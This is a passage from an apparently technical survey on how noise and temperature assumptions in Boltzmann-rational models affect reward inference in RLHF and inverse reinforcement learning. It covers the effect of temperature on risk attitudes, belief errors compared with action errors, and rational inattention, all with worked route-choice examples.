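More options make the shared-reward assumption testable. If Ann and her colleague differ only in β, her log-odds must be 2.6 times the colleague's for every pair of routes. Failing this test would count against a shared reward, but passing it would not show whether the colleague is less careful or cares 2.6 times less about every difference between the routes. Even a successful estimate of expertise therefore assumes that people feel equally strongly. More comparisons also cannot determine whether to estimate an average utility, one for each subgroup, one for each person,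 or some robust aggregate. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that this choice is the main statistical challenge.

### One person in different situations

Temperature can also vary within one person. Suppose a walker prefers flat routes to hilly ones by 1 unit, and clean air to dirty air by 1 unit. Hills are easy to see, so β is 2 for that choice, while air quality is hard to judge, so β is 0.5. The walker picks the flat route 88 per cent of the time and the clean one 62 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumes β = 1 for both choices infers gaps of 2 and 0.5, and concludes that flatness matters four times as much as clean air. If β were the same for both choices, the ratio between the inferred gaps would be right even if β were not 1.

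Xing describes such choices as hard because the difference is hidden, not because the options are close, and shows that confusing the two kinds of difficulty can reverse a ranking. Suppose routes A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A's advantage is hard to notice, so people choose it only 60 per cent of the time over either B or C. B's advantage over C is obvious, and people choose B 88 per cent of the time. The majority prefers the better route in every pair, but if people compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first.

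If a single reward explained these data, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C would add up to those of A over C, but they add up to 2.4 and the log-odds of A over C are only 0.4. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes between pairs of language models on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site. They accounted for 4.2 per cent of the squared size of the log-odds, against 2.5 per cent expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008). The result weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, and the loss in predictive accuracy was small. The votes also mix many people and questions, so the inconsistency need not come from attention. This test only works when the comparisons form a loop. The walker's choices about hills and air contain no loop, so the test would not detect the false fourfold ratio.

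Response times may help here, as they do with a single temperature. In the bar-angle task, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap between them was largest. But someone might take a long time over a large difference that is hard to see. *ResponseRank* (2025) therefore compares signals of preference strength only within groups of similar comparisons, where differences in difficulty should matter less.

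Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, makes β a function of the state and multiplies each state's reward by its β. Only this product affects behaviour, so, as Lerner notes, varying β adds nothing when modelling one person. Lerner therefore proposes observing several people who share a reward but have different strengths. This isn't enough if both functions are unrestricted, because the analyst could double the reward for crossing a bridge, halve everyone's β there, and predict the same behaviour. The method also has to rely on the assumption that reward and β are both weighted sums of known features of the state. The work is preliminary, as Lerner reports recovering the parameters of simulated agents in a grid world but did not run most of the planned experiments.

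Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature of a task its own β and collect new evidence to separate β from reward. Their robot learns from demonstrations how to carry a coffee cup. If people carry the cup at widely varying distances from a laptop, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot detects the variation, says it is unsure about the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. The fitting procedure then sets β low for the laptop and high for everything else in the original demonstrations, and the reverse in the new ones.

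In a study with 12 people, demonstrations given after an explanation of this kind improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale, while demonstrations without guidance worsened it by 0.018. Much of this difference came from the weighting. Without it, demonstrations that followed an explanation also worsened the reward, by 0.017, and when the researchers weighted every condition's demonstrations the same way, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The researchers had told participants that all four features mattered, and the explanation always named the right one. The study therefore tests whether people can direct their attention when asked, but it doesn't cover people who really don't care about the laptop.

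### Lowering β for choices that look biased

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each comparison. A language model acts as judge and estimates D, the probability that the answer a person chose reflects a cognitive bias. Then

β = σ(k(θ − D)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, θ is a threshold, and k controls how sharply β falls around it. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.40 and k was 30, so an answer with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. This is close to an on/off switch.

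The researchers used two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions on eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy, and CogBias has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. They reduced each question to a choice between a biased and an unbiased answer, then simulated human labels, three quarters of them for the biased answer. They fitted a reward to these labels and used it to fine-tune a small language model, Mistral-7B.

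The fine-tuned model gave the unbiased answer to 1.8 per cent of CogBias test questions with β fixed at 1 and 67.6 per cent with the adjusted β, compared with 42.4 per cent before fine-tuning. On BRU, the adjusted β gave 49.2 per cent and the fixed β about 10 per cent, but BRU had only 21 test questions, and the improvement over the original model was not significant. Raising the share of biased labels to five in six reduced the adjusted β's CogBias result to 53.5 per cent. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1, as expected if a common β only rescales the reward. Random values didn't help either, since they favour neither answer.

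Success depended heavily on how well the judge identified the more biased answer. Across the 21 CogBias biases where it was right over 85 per cent of the time, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points. For the four where it was right less than 55 per cent of the time, accuracy rose by at most 1 point. The judge also needed some correction. For CogBias, the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases it consistently got wrong, and reversed its scores on those.

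### What a low β does to the fit

Let Δ be the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Fitting the reward raises log σ(βΔ), and the derivative with respect to Δ, β·σ(−βΔ), measures how strongly each label pushes Δ upwards. At Δ = 0 the derivative is β/2, so lowering β from 0.95 to 0.05 reduces it from about 0.48 to 0.025.

With three labels for the biased answer, one for the unbiased answer, and β = 1 for all four, the pulls balance when the biased answer is ahead by 1.10. If the judge instead gives the biased choices D = 0.5 and the unbiased choice D = 0.3, the pulls from the same four choices balance when the unbiased answer is ahead by 2.6. If the judge swaps those scores, the pulls from these choices again balance at a different point, with the biased answer ahead by 4.9.

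However, a low β weakens a label's effect only while the reward gap Δ is near zero. As Δ grows, σ(−βΔ) falls slowly when β is small, so the label keeps widening the gap after a high-β label would have almost no effect. If all the labels on a pair have the same β and a share p of them favour one answer, the gap settles at logit(p)/β, where logit(p) is the log-odds. For a three-to-one split, that is 1.10 at β = 1 and 22 at β = 0.05. A judge that flagged all four choices as doubtful would make the inferred preference for the biased answer twenty times as strong, if training ran long enough. Multiplying each label's log-likelihood by a weight instead of lowering β avoids this problem, because equal weights leave the gap at 1.10.

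No positive β can describe a systematic bias, because every positive β makes the better answer more likely than the worse one. Horter and colleagues avoid this by letting β depend on which answer the person chose. But the formula is then no longer a model of a noisy chooser, because the probabilities of the two answers can add up to more than one. At the gap of 2.6, they are 0.92 for the unbiased answer and 0.47 for the biased one. Their comparison on BRU suggests that the method works because of this dependence. When β reflected only how likely the question was to provoke bias, accuracy was 9.4 per cent, no better than with a fixed β. When it reflected the chosen answer alone, accuracy was 54.6 per cent. In effect, the method counts the judge's assessment as an extra vote on each question, which can outweigh the people's votes.

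Reinterpreting a choice as a mistake is reasonable when the mistake can be checked. Anyone can check the gambler's fallacy, because it is a false belief about chance. But someone who keeps going to a dull club after thirty years might be committing the sunk-cost fallacy or might be loyal to old friends, and the inferred reward will depend on which explanation the judge chooses. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, and reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. Those experiments can show that people tend to honour sunk costs, but not that this person is making a mistake by going to the club.

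## How temperature becomes an attitude to risk when outcomes are uncertain

In the examples so far, temperature has described how consistently a demonstrator picks the better option. Under the optimality-variable derivation, temperature also affects which option counts as better when outcomes are uncertain.

Suppose a walker can go home by the road, for a reward of −1, or cut across a field. The field gives a reward of 0 if it is dry and −4 if it is flooded, and the two are equally likely. The walker can't tell which it is until it is too late to turn back. The field's average reward is −2, so a walker who cares only about average reward should prefer the road.

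To condition on optimality, we need the probability that every step from now on is a "yes". This is exp(r/α) for the present step, multiplied by the average of the same probability over the possible next states. Let Q(s,a) be α times the logarithm of the whole product, and V(s′) be α times the logarithm of the probability at the next state. Apart from a constant for the number of actions,

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + α log E[exp(V(s′)/α)].

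The causal-entropy model assumes that the demonstrator controls only their actions, and it replaces the log-expectation term with the ordinary average E[V(s′)]. Levine points out that with the log-expectation term, one very good outcome can dominate the result even when terrible outcomes are likely.

At α = 1 the field is worth ln(½·e⁰ + ½·e⁻⁴) = −0.675, which is more than the road is worth. Exact inference, which computes the conditional probabilities without approximation, therefore predicts that the walker takes the field 58 per cent of the time. In the causal-entropy model, the field is worth −2 and the predicted figure is 27 per cent.

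### An assumed influence over luck

Conditioning on "yes" changes the weather as well as the walker. Dry crossings are much more likely to be "optimal" than wet ones, so by Bayes' rule the probability that a crossing is dry rises from 50 to 98 per cent. Levine's interpretation is that the demonstrator has some control over chance events, but pays a penalty for moving them away from their true probabilities. A standard identity makes this precise:

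α log E_p[exp(V/α)] = max over q of { E_q[V] − α·KL(q‖p) }.

Here p is the true distribution of outcomes, q is any other distribution, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) measures how far q departs from p. Under the best q in the example, the field is dry 98 per cent of the time. Subtracting the penalty of 0.603 from the resulting average reward of −0.072 gives −0.675.

The trajectory formula gives a reward reached with 50 per cent probability the same weight as a certain reward that is lower by α ln 2, or 0.69 at α = 1, however bad the alternative outcome is. Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with a shortcut that leads to a reward of 1 or −100 with equal probability, and a longer path that always leads to the 1. If the delay is discounted enough, the formula favours the shortcut, although the shortcut's expected return is always lower.

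Some people may think this way. *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error* (2014) simulates gamblers by multiplying the probability of each outcome by a factor based on the exponential of its value. The paper interprets this as an unhealthy belief that one controls the outcomes of one's actions, and contrasts it with a healthy belief that one controls the actions themselves. But an analyst who uses exact inference assumes that every demonstrator has the first belief.

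### Temperature as the price of luck

Because α multiplies the penalty, a higher temperature makes luck more expensive and the model less risk-seeking.

| α | Field's value, exact inference | Takes the field, exact inference | Takes the field, causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.07 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | −0.675 | 58% | 27% |
| 4 | −1.52 | 47% | 44% |

The ranking of the two routes reverses at α = 1.64. As α falls towards zero, the field's value approaches that of its best outcome, and as α grows, it approaches the average. At high temperatures, the field's value is roughly the average plus the variance divided by 2α. The variance here is 4, so at α = 4 the approximation gives −1.5.

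The first row is the most troubling. A low temperature is supposed to describe someone who rarely makes mistakes, yet exact inference predicts that this person will almost always take the option with the worse average. One number controls both consistency and appetite for risk, so the model has no way to describe someone who is consistent and cautious. (Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving α.)

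The link between temperature and risk can also change a controller's behaviour unexpectedly. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) describes a method that re-estimates the scale of its exponential likelihood as it learns. As the average cost falls, the inverse temperature rises, so the controller becomes more risk-seeking.

Engineers sometimes want a learner to be optimistic, and *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds optimistic learning methods from a family of risk-seeking measures that includes the log-expectation as a special case. Optimism is a legitimate choice when designing a learner, but an analyst who wants to know what a walker values has to use the walker's own attitude to risk.

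### Fitting the formula to a cautious person

An analyst can also work the example backwards, from the walker's choices to the rewards. The analyst sees a walker take the field 27 per cent of the time, assumes α = 1, and knows the rewards for the road and the dry field but not the reward for a flooded field, −L.

Under the causal-entropy model, the answer is −4. Under exact inference, the field is worth ln(½ + ½e^(−L)), which can't fall below ln ½ = −0.693, so the predicted rate of taking the field can't fall below 57.6 per cent. Raising L from 4 to infinity lowers the prediction by only half a percentage point, from 58.1 per cent. Because the walker takes the field less often than that, every increase in L improves the fit slightly. The best estimate of L is therefore infinite, and the analyst would mistake ordinary caution for an unlimited dislike of wet feet.

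In practice, software would stop at a finite number that depends mostly on its prior or stopping rule. Suppose it returns −50, and a machine that maximises expected return then plans the walker's route. The machine would choose the road over the field whenever the chance of flooding exceeded 2 per cent, whereas with the correct reward of −4 it would do so only above 25 per cent. The machine is far more cautious than the walker because the inference assumed that the walker loved risk.

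The bad fit should warn the analyst, since even the best prediction is more than double the observed rate. However, the warning disappears if the reward for the road can vary too. With L = 4, a road reward of +0.325 reproduces the 27 per cent exactly, but it makes the road better than a dry field. This happens whatever the temperature, because under exact inference

P(field)/P(road) ≥ ½ · exp((r_dry − r_road)/α).

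If a dry field is better than the road, the right-hand side is more than one half, so the walker must take the field more than a third of the time. The formula therefore implies that anyone who takes it less often prefers the road even to a dry field. The analyst can test this on days when the walker knows the field is dry. The fitted rewards predict that the walker will take it 42 per cent of the time, while the original rewards of 0 and −1 predict 73 per cent.

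### Rare, very good outcomes

Exact inference is very sensitive to the reward of the good outcome, though it barely responds to how bad the other one is. For example, a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of a reward of 20, and nothing otherwise, has an average reward of 0.00002, but exact inference at α = 1 values it at 6.2. If the prize is 40 instead, the value rises to 26.2.

If the reward has no upper limit, an option's value can be infinite even when its average reward is finite. For an exponentially distributed reward with a mean of 2, E[exp(R/α)] is finite only when α is greater than 2. In the park example, by contrast, raising the temperature made the sum infinite. For a heavier-tailed reward that exceeds x with probability x⁻³ for every x above 1, the average is 1.5 but E[exp(R/α)] is infinite at every α. Even a one-in-a-million chance of drawing from this distribution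 would make an option infinitely valuable, and the model would predict that everyone takes it.

An upper bound on reward prevents this, because the value can't exceed the bound. But the bound doesn't guarantee a sensible value. In the lottery ticket example, doubling the largest possible reward can quadruple the value of an option that almost never delivers it. In the causal-entropy model, a finite average reward is enough to keep the value finite.

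### When chance has a limited effect

Ziebart and colleagues saw in 2008 that chance complicates their trajectory model. They began with a distribution that fixes the result of every action in advance and has a separate Z for each set of results. In the example, this describes a walker who learns beforehand whether the field is flooded. This walker chooses the field 73 per cent of the time when it is dry and 5 per cent when it is flooded, or 39 per cent overall.

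Because this distribution is generally intractable, they assumed that chance has a limited effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every set of results. These assumptions give the trajectory formula and its log-expectation backup. In the example, Z is 1.37 when the field is dry and 0.39 when it is flooded, and treating the two as equal raises the prediction from 39 to 58 per cent. The approximation did not affect their taxi experiment, because they modelled Pittsburgh's roads as deterministic. But in a deterministic model, a driver who avoids a road because its traffic is unpredictable will appear to dislike the road itself.

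The bias also arises because the trajectory version maximises the entropy of whole trajectories. As Rawat and Rust note, this entropy includes the randomness of the world as well as that of the demonstrator's choices. Uncertain results therefore count in an action's favour.

### Fixing the dynamics

Levine's repair is to keep the true probabilities of chance events and vary only the policy. Among all the trajectory distributions q that some policy could really produce, we look for the one closest to the exact answer p, as measured by KL(q‖p). The probabilities of chance events appear in both distributions and cancel, so that minimising the divergence means maximising

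E[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ)/α − log π(aₜ|sₜ) ) ].

The demonstrator in the causal-entropy model maximises exactly this quantity multiplied by α. This is variational inference, which chooses the best approximation from a restricted family. Rawat (2026) presents the same correction in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* and regards the optimism as an artifact of exact inference.

It is tempting to conclude that fixing the dynamics is what makes the model neutral to risk, but this is only half of the explanation. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, also keep the true dynamics, but measure closeness with a family of divergences indexed by a number η greater than −1. At α = 1, their backup is

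Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − (1/η) · log E[exp(−ηV(s′))].

As η approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, which gives the causal-entropy model. As η approaches −1, it becomes the log-expectation, and the policy approaches that of exact inference. Positive values of η make the policy risk-averse. When outcomes are certain, every η gives the same policy. The risk neutrality of the causal-entropy model therefore comes from the choice of KL(q‖p), which was made without reference to human behaviour.

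### What neutrality assumes

The causal-entropy model is neutral to risk in reward, not necessarily in money. Someone may turn down a fair bet of £100 because winning would add less reward than losing would take away. The model can represent this person by giving each extra pound a smaller reward than the last, as economists usually do.

But rewards add up over steps, which limits the attitudes to risk that the model can represent. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of choosing between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to be more willing to gamble if they have already earned €1,000 than if they have earned nothing. If the state leaves out past earnings, the causal-entropy model must predict the same choice in both cases. Exact inference has the same limitation.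 Since exp((y + x)/α) = exp(y/α)·exp(x/α), past earnings y multiply the weight of every option by the same factor, exp(y/α).

Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 lab members what they would do in a five-step problem with monetary rewards, and 10 members' answers depended on how much they had earned so far. The sample is small and the participants only described their choices, but the result suggests that such dependence is common. Their model separates the reward, which describes the task, from a utility function U, which describes the attitude to risk. The demonstrator maximises the average of U(return), and is risk-seeking if U is convex and risk-averse if U is concave.

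### Inferring the attitude to risk

If attitudes to risk can vary, the same behaviour is consistent with many different rewards. The table applies a softmax with α = 1 to four ways of valuing the field. The last column gives the reward an analyst would infer for a flooded field if a walker crosses the field 27 per cent of the time.

| Attitude to risk | Value if flooding is −4 | Predicted rate | Inferred reward for flooding |
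|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference (η → −1) | −0.675 | 58% | −∞ |
| Neutral (η → 0) | −2 | 27% | −4 |
| Averse (η = 1) | −3.325 | 9% | −2.62 |
| Average of the worst 5% of outcomes | −4 | 5% | −2 |

We can't tell from the walker's record whether they hate wet feet or uncertainty. Observations from a drier season would help. If the field floods only one time in four, the last three rows, with their inferred rewards, predict that the walker will cross it 50, 39 and 27 per cent of the time respectively.

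Lazzati and Metelli prove a similar result for their model, even when the reward is known. Two utility functions can both explain a person's behaviour perfectly in one environment but have no optimal policy in common in another. Observing the person's optimal policies in every possible environment would determine the utility function uniquely, but no analyst could do that in practice. Learning the reward and the utility together is harder, and they leave it for future work.

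The last row of the table uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), which Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) use at the 5 per cent level by default in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They infer a probability distribution for each reward, because a method that matches only average returns may not distinguish two distributions with the same average. Their method compares the full distributions of returns and looks for rewards under which the expert is at least as likely as the learner to exceed any given return. This can recover the spread of a reward as well as its average. However, Wu, Zhao and Wu fix the risk measure before each run, so the method doesn't infer how cautious the demonstrator is.

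A risk-averse model also needs a limit on losses. With η = 1, the backup contains E[exp(−V)], which can be infinite if losses are unbounded, even when the average loss is finite. The upper bound on reward that the optimality variable requires doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't limit losses.

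## Whether errors lie in actions or in beliefs

In the previous section, the walker knew that the field floods half the time, and the analyst knew that the walker knew. Suppose instead that the walker believes the chance is different. In the causal-entropy model with α = 1, a walker who crosses 27 per cent of the time values the field at −2. If a dry field is worth 0, that value is the believed chance of flooding times the reward for a flooded field. A reward of −4 fits a believed chance of 50 per cent, −2.5 fits 80 per cent and −8 fits 25 per cent. Only the product affects the choice, so an analyst who gets the believed chance wrong by some factor also gets the walker's dislike of wet feet wrong by that factor.

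A false belief is one of several errors that can precede an action. A walker choosing between a road and a field might mistake a shadow for water (perception), wrongly conclude after a wet week that the field is flooded (belief), forget that the far gate locks at six (planning), misjudge how unpleasant wet feet will be (valuation), or mean to take the road but turn into the field out of habit (final choice).

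Researchers put the randomness in different places. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* attributes inconsistent choices to trial-to-trial variation in the brain's value signals. In *Efficiently irrational*, Glimcher (2022) argues that such inconsistency is a sensible trade-off, because representing values more precisely takes more energy. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) study robots that learn from demonstrations, and use one Boltzmann distribution for the demonstrator's choice of a plan and another for its execution. However, their model still assumes that the demonstrator plans in the scene as the robot's cameras reconstruct it.

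The standard exponentiated-return model computes values from the true dynamics and puts all the randomness in the final choice. The random-utility reading moves the randomness into the values, but the demonstrator's beliefs are still correct.

### What happens when the stakes rise

To allow for mistaken beliefs, let b stand for a belief the demonstrator might hold, P(b) for how often they hold it, and Q_b(a) for the expected return of action a if b were true. Then

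P(a) = Σ_b P(b) · exp(Q_b(a)/α) / Σ_a′ exp(Q_b(a′)/α).

This is a mixture of softmaxes, one for each belief. The standard model is the special case in which the demonstrator always holds the true belief.

Suppose one of two options is better by Δ, and the demonstrator is right about which one with probability q. Writing out the two terms of the mixture gives

P(error) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1) / (1 + exp(Δ/α)).

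The second term shrinks to zero as the stakes Δ rise, but the first stays the same. The table shows the error rate for α = 0.91, the temperature at which a gap of 1 produces a three-to-one split.

| Stakes (Δ) | Noise in the action only | Noise in the belief only (q = 0.75) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 25% | 25.2% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 25% | 25% |

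The person in the third column always acts on their belief, which is right three times in four. An analyst who uses the standard model with α = 1 infers a reward gap of 1.10 whether 1 unit or 1,000 units are at stake, and so concludes that this person barely distinguishes small stakes from large ones. If the analyst instead knows the stakes and fits the temperature, the result is 0.91 for 1 unit and 910 for 1,000 units.

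The same thing happens when beliefs vary continuously. Suppose a walker's estimate of the minutes saved by the short way is m plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation s, and each minute is worth w. The estimated difference in reward between the routes is w·(m + error), so raising w increases the true difference and the noise in the same proportion. The walker therefore picks the better route with probability Φ(m/s) whatever the value of w, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The standard model, by contrast, keeps the noise at a fixed size in units of reward.

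Adding a known payment to one option also distinguishes the two accounts. In the earlier toll example, a walker took the short way three times in four, and a £1 toll produced an even split. If the noise is in the action, a 50p toll should reduce the short way's share to 63 per cent. If the error is instead in the belief, the walker might be sure each day that one route is better by £4, and be right about which three times in four. Any toll below £4 would then leave the share at 75 per cent, and a toll above £4 would reduce it to zero.

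Better evidence should also reduce errors that come from beliefs. If reports are independent and each is right three times in four, a person who follows the majority will err 25 per cent of the time with one report, 16 per cent with three and 10 per cent with five. Someone who already knows which option is better learns nothing from further reports, so their slips should continue at the same rate.

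However, better evidence can also make errors in the action rarer, so this half of the test does not cleanly separate the two kinds of error. A person who is 75 per cent sure which option is better, and who takes that uncertainty into account, sees an expected gap of only 0.75Δ − 0.25Δ = 0.5Δ. At 90 per cent confidence the expected gap is 0.8Δ, and the final softmax produces fewer errors when the gap is wider. The stakes half is also imperfect, because people may look harder when more depends on the answer. Noisy beliefs are therefore still possible if errors become rarer as stakes rise, although errors that stay constant are good evidence of them.

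### Experiments on noisy inference

*Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) describes a task designed to show where noise enters a decision. Participants watched a sequence of 2 to 16 tilted patterns, called cards, at about three a second, then said which of two or three decks the computer had drawn them all from. Each deck had its own typical tilt. An ideal observer would work out how strongly each card favours each deck, add up this evidence, and choose the deck with the highest total.

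People can do worse than the ideal observer by misperceiving a tilt, by misjudging the evidence or adding it up wrongly, or by not choosing the deck that their own total favours. Error counts can't separate these causes, because errors become rarer with more cards in all three cases. The researchers therefore measured, in units of evidence, how much people's choices varied around the ideal observer's. Noise in the final choice is added only once, so its variance should be the same after 2 cards as after 16. The variance should grow with the number of cards if the noise is in the inference, because each card adds more.

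Among 22 participants, the variability grew almost in a straight line, so the final choice can't be its only source. Noisy perception could also produce growth, but only if people confused tilts about 19 to 23 degrees apart. In a second experiment, with 17 people, a tone on half the trials told participants to judge only the last card. Their discrimination threshold on those trials was 2.4 degrees, far too small to explain the errors on the full task.

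When the researchers fitted noise in perception, inference and the final choice together, they attributed 89 per cent of the variability to inference in the first experiment and 96 per cent in the second. The final choice accounted for 5.5 and 3.2 per cent. In the first experiment, noise in inference alone would have made 13 per cent of choices differ from the ideal observer's, compared with 3 per cent for noise in the final choice and 2 per cent for noise in perception.

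In a third experiment, 18 people saw each sequence twice without being told. Someone with a fixed bias would give the same answer both times, while random noise would make the answers differ. The researchers attributed about a third of the shortfall to systematic biases, such as giving too much weight to recent cards. The other two thirds was random and arose mostly in the inference, so even an analyst who knew every bias could not predict it.

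Later work has found similar results. *Premature commitment to uncertain decisions during human NMDA receptor hypofunction*, a study of the drug ketamine, divided errors into the same three sources. It located the errors in inference under both ketamine and a placebo, and detected none in perception or the final choice. *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*, by Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart, found that people were right 76.9 per cent of the time in a related task, compared with the 87.0 per cent that ideal inference would have achieved with the same visual noise.

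A softmax with one temperature applied to the correct totals is the wrong model for these tasks. If the variance of the noise is proportional to the number of cards, it is eight times as large after 16 cards as after 2, so the standard deviation is nearly three times as large. An analyst who fitted α to short sequences would have to almost triple it for long ones, even though the participants' goal had not changed.

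It is less clear how far the result extends to choices about what a person wants. The cards were ambiguous by design and arrived quickly, so most of the task's difficulty was in the inference. A person choosing between two familiar lunches has little evidence to add up. Drugowitsch and colleagues also varied the amount of evidence but not the stakes, so their experiments do not show whether the noise would have fallen if more had depended on the answer.

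### A false belief that never changes

Unlike random errors in belief, which vary from day to day, a fixed false belief produces perfectly consistent behaviour. For example, a driver who dislikes spending time on the road, but wrongly thinks the main road is closed, takes a detour every morning that adds 15 minutes to the trip.

Suppose the analyst knows the road is open and considers two possibilities: the driver prefers the main road by 1 unit, or prefers the detour by 1 unit, perhaps for the scenery. With α = 1, each detour multiplies the odds that the driver prefers the detour by e, or about 2.72. Even if the analyst starts at a thousand to one in favour of the main road, the odds are about even after a week. After 20 days, they are about 485,000 to one in favour of the detour. Each observation is accurate but makes the analyst more confident of something false. A navigation app that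 acted on this inferred reward would send the driver the long way round even when the driver was late and knew the road was open.

Adding a third possibility, that the driver wants to save time but wrongly thinks the road is closed, prevents this false certainty. But if the liking for the detour can be of any size, a strong liking and a false belief both predict a detour every day. Observing more such mornings can't distinguish them, so the answer depends on how plausible the analyst thought each explanation was at the start.

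Evidence about a driver's beliefs can help show whether an error lies in actions or in beliefs. Suppose a driver takes another route for 20 days, then hears from a neighbour that the road is open and takes it every day for the next 20. The false-belief explanation predicts this change. The standard model has no variable for the neighbour's remark, so it treats all 40 days alike and infers from the 20 trips by each route that the driver is indifferent between them.

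Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. A method that assumes the person has full knowledge would infer that they wanted a walk. Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. This person may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about their preferences. The analyst can also be the one with the false belief, as when the person knows that the main road is closed but the analyst's outdated map shows it as open.

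### When inattention produces a softmax

Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* gives a good economic argument for the exponential formula. It shows that a person who never makes a mistake in the final choice can still produce a softmax if gathering information reduces their utility. The person starts with beliefs about how good each option is, decides what to find out, and then takes the option that looks best. They may investigate anything in any amount of detail, but they lose λ units of utility for each unit by which they expect to reduce their uncertainty, measured by entropy. Finding out the answer to a yes-or-no question when they consider both answers equally likely reduces their utility by λ ln 2, or about 0.69λ.

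Let v(a,s) be the reward of action a when the world is in state s, and P(a|s) the probability of taking a in that state. Let P(a) be the average of that probability over all the states the person thinks possible. Two findings that lead to the same action would be a waste of money, so the person buys only as much information as the action reveals about the state. The problem is then to maximise

E[v(a,s)] − λ · E[ln(P(a|s)/P(a))].

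If we hold P(a) fixed, this is the problem of maximising reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference distribution, and the solution in each state is

P(a|s) = P(a) · exp(v(a,s)/λ) / Σ_a′ P(a′) · exp(v(a′,s)/λ).

The penalty is smallest when the reference P(a) is the true average of P(a|s), so we can treat the person as optimising P(a) and P(a|s) together. This lets us hold P(a) fixed while solving for P(a|s). We then find a P(a) that equals the average of the P(a|s) it produces.

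The information cost λ takes the place of the temperature. As stakes rise, information becomes more worth acquiring and errors become rarer, even though all of them are errors of belief. The stakes test therefore cannot distinguish a rationally inattentive person from someone whose hand slips. A person who errs equally often at stakes of 1 unit and 1,000 units fits neither account, unless they had no way to get more information.

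The term P(a) reflects how good each option looked before the person investigated, and it adds ln(P(a)/P(a′)) to the log-odds between two actions. If nothing distinguishes the options in advance, this addition is zero and the model reduces to the ordinary softmax. Otherwise, inferring rewards with the ordinary softmax means treating the effect of the person's prior expectations as a preference.

Suppose the main road is better than the back road by 1 when the main road is clear and worse by 1 when it is jammed. The driver knows that the main road is clear six days in ten, and λ = 1. Solving the equations gives the following figures.

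| | Takes the main road | Log-odds | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear days | 87% | 1.93 | 1 |
| Jammed days | 48% | −0.07 | −1 |
| All days | 72% | | |

An analyst who applies the standard model with α = 1 reads the log-odds as reward gaps and concludes that this driver loves a clear main road and barely minds a jam. Both estimated gaps are too high by ln(0.72/0.28) = 0.93. Their difference, 2.00, is correct because P(a) is the same on both kinds of day and cancels. The analyst can therefore recover how much the driver minds a jam, in units of λ, by comparing days that looked alike to the driver beforehand. With data from clear days only, the analyst cannot separate the true reward gap of 1 from the 0.93 added by the driver's expectation.

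If the main road is clear nine days in ten, this driver never checks and takes it every day, even when it is jammed. Checking is worthwhile in this example only when the gap exceeds λ ln 9, or 2.20λ, so the driver's choices on jammed days show only that a jam is not bad enough to be worth checking for. At a gap of 5, the driver does check and takes the main road on only 6 per cent of jammed days.

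Rational inattention also makes predictions that the ordinary softmax does not. Suppose a walker takes the short path three times in four, and the council opens a second path that the walker knows is identical to the short one. A softmax predicts that the walker will take one of the two short paths 86 per cent of the time. Matějka and McKay prove that a rationally inattentive person ignores such duplicates, so the combined share stays at 75 per cent. They also show that a new option can make an existing one more popular by giving the person a reason to investigate. No random-utility model allows this increase.

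So the reply preserves the exponential form but not its usual interpretation. To infer the reward, an analyst has to know what the person expected beforehand, and P(a) changes whenever those expectations, the payoffs or λ change. If the city publishes a live traffic map, λ falls and the driver makes fewer errors, so an analyst using the standard model infers stronger preferences.

The theory also assumes that people choose the right amount of attention, which requires knowing how unreliable their own thinking is. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, argue that people often don't know this. In six experiments on judging the average tilt of a group of patterns, they tested whether people allow for noise in what they see but overlook the noise they add when combining what they see. Someone who overlooks this added noise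 would stop gathering evidence too early. Rational inattention also doesn't help with the driver's detour. A driver who is certain that the road is closed sees no reason to gather information about it, so the false belief lasts however easy it becomes to check.

### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

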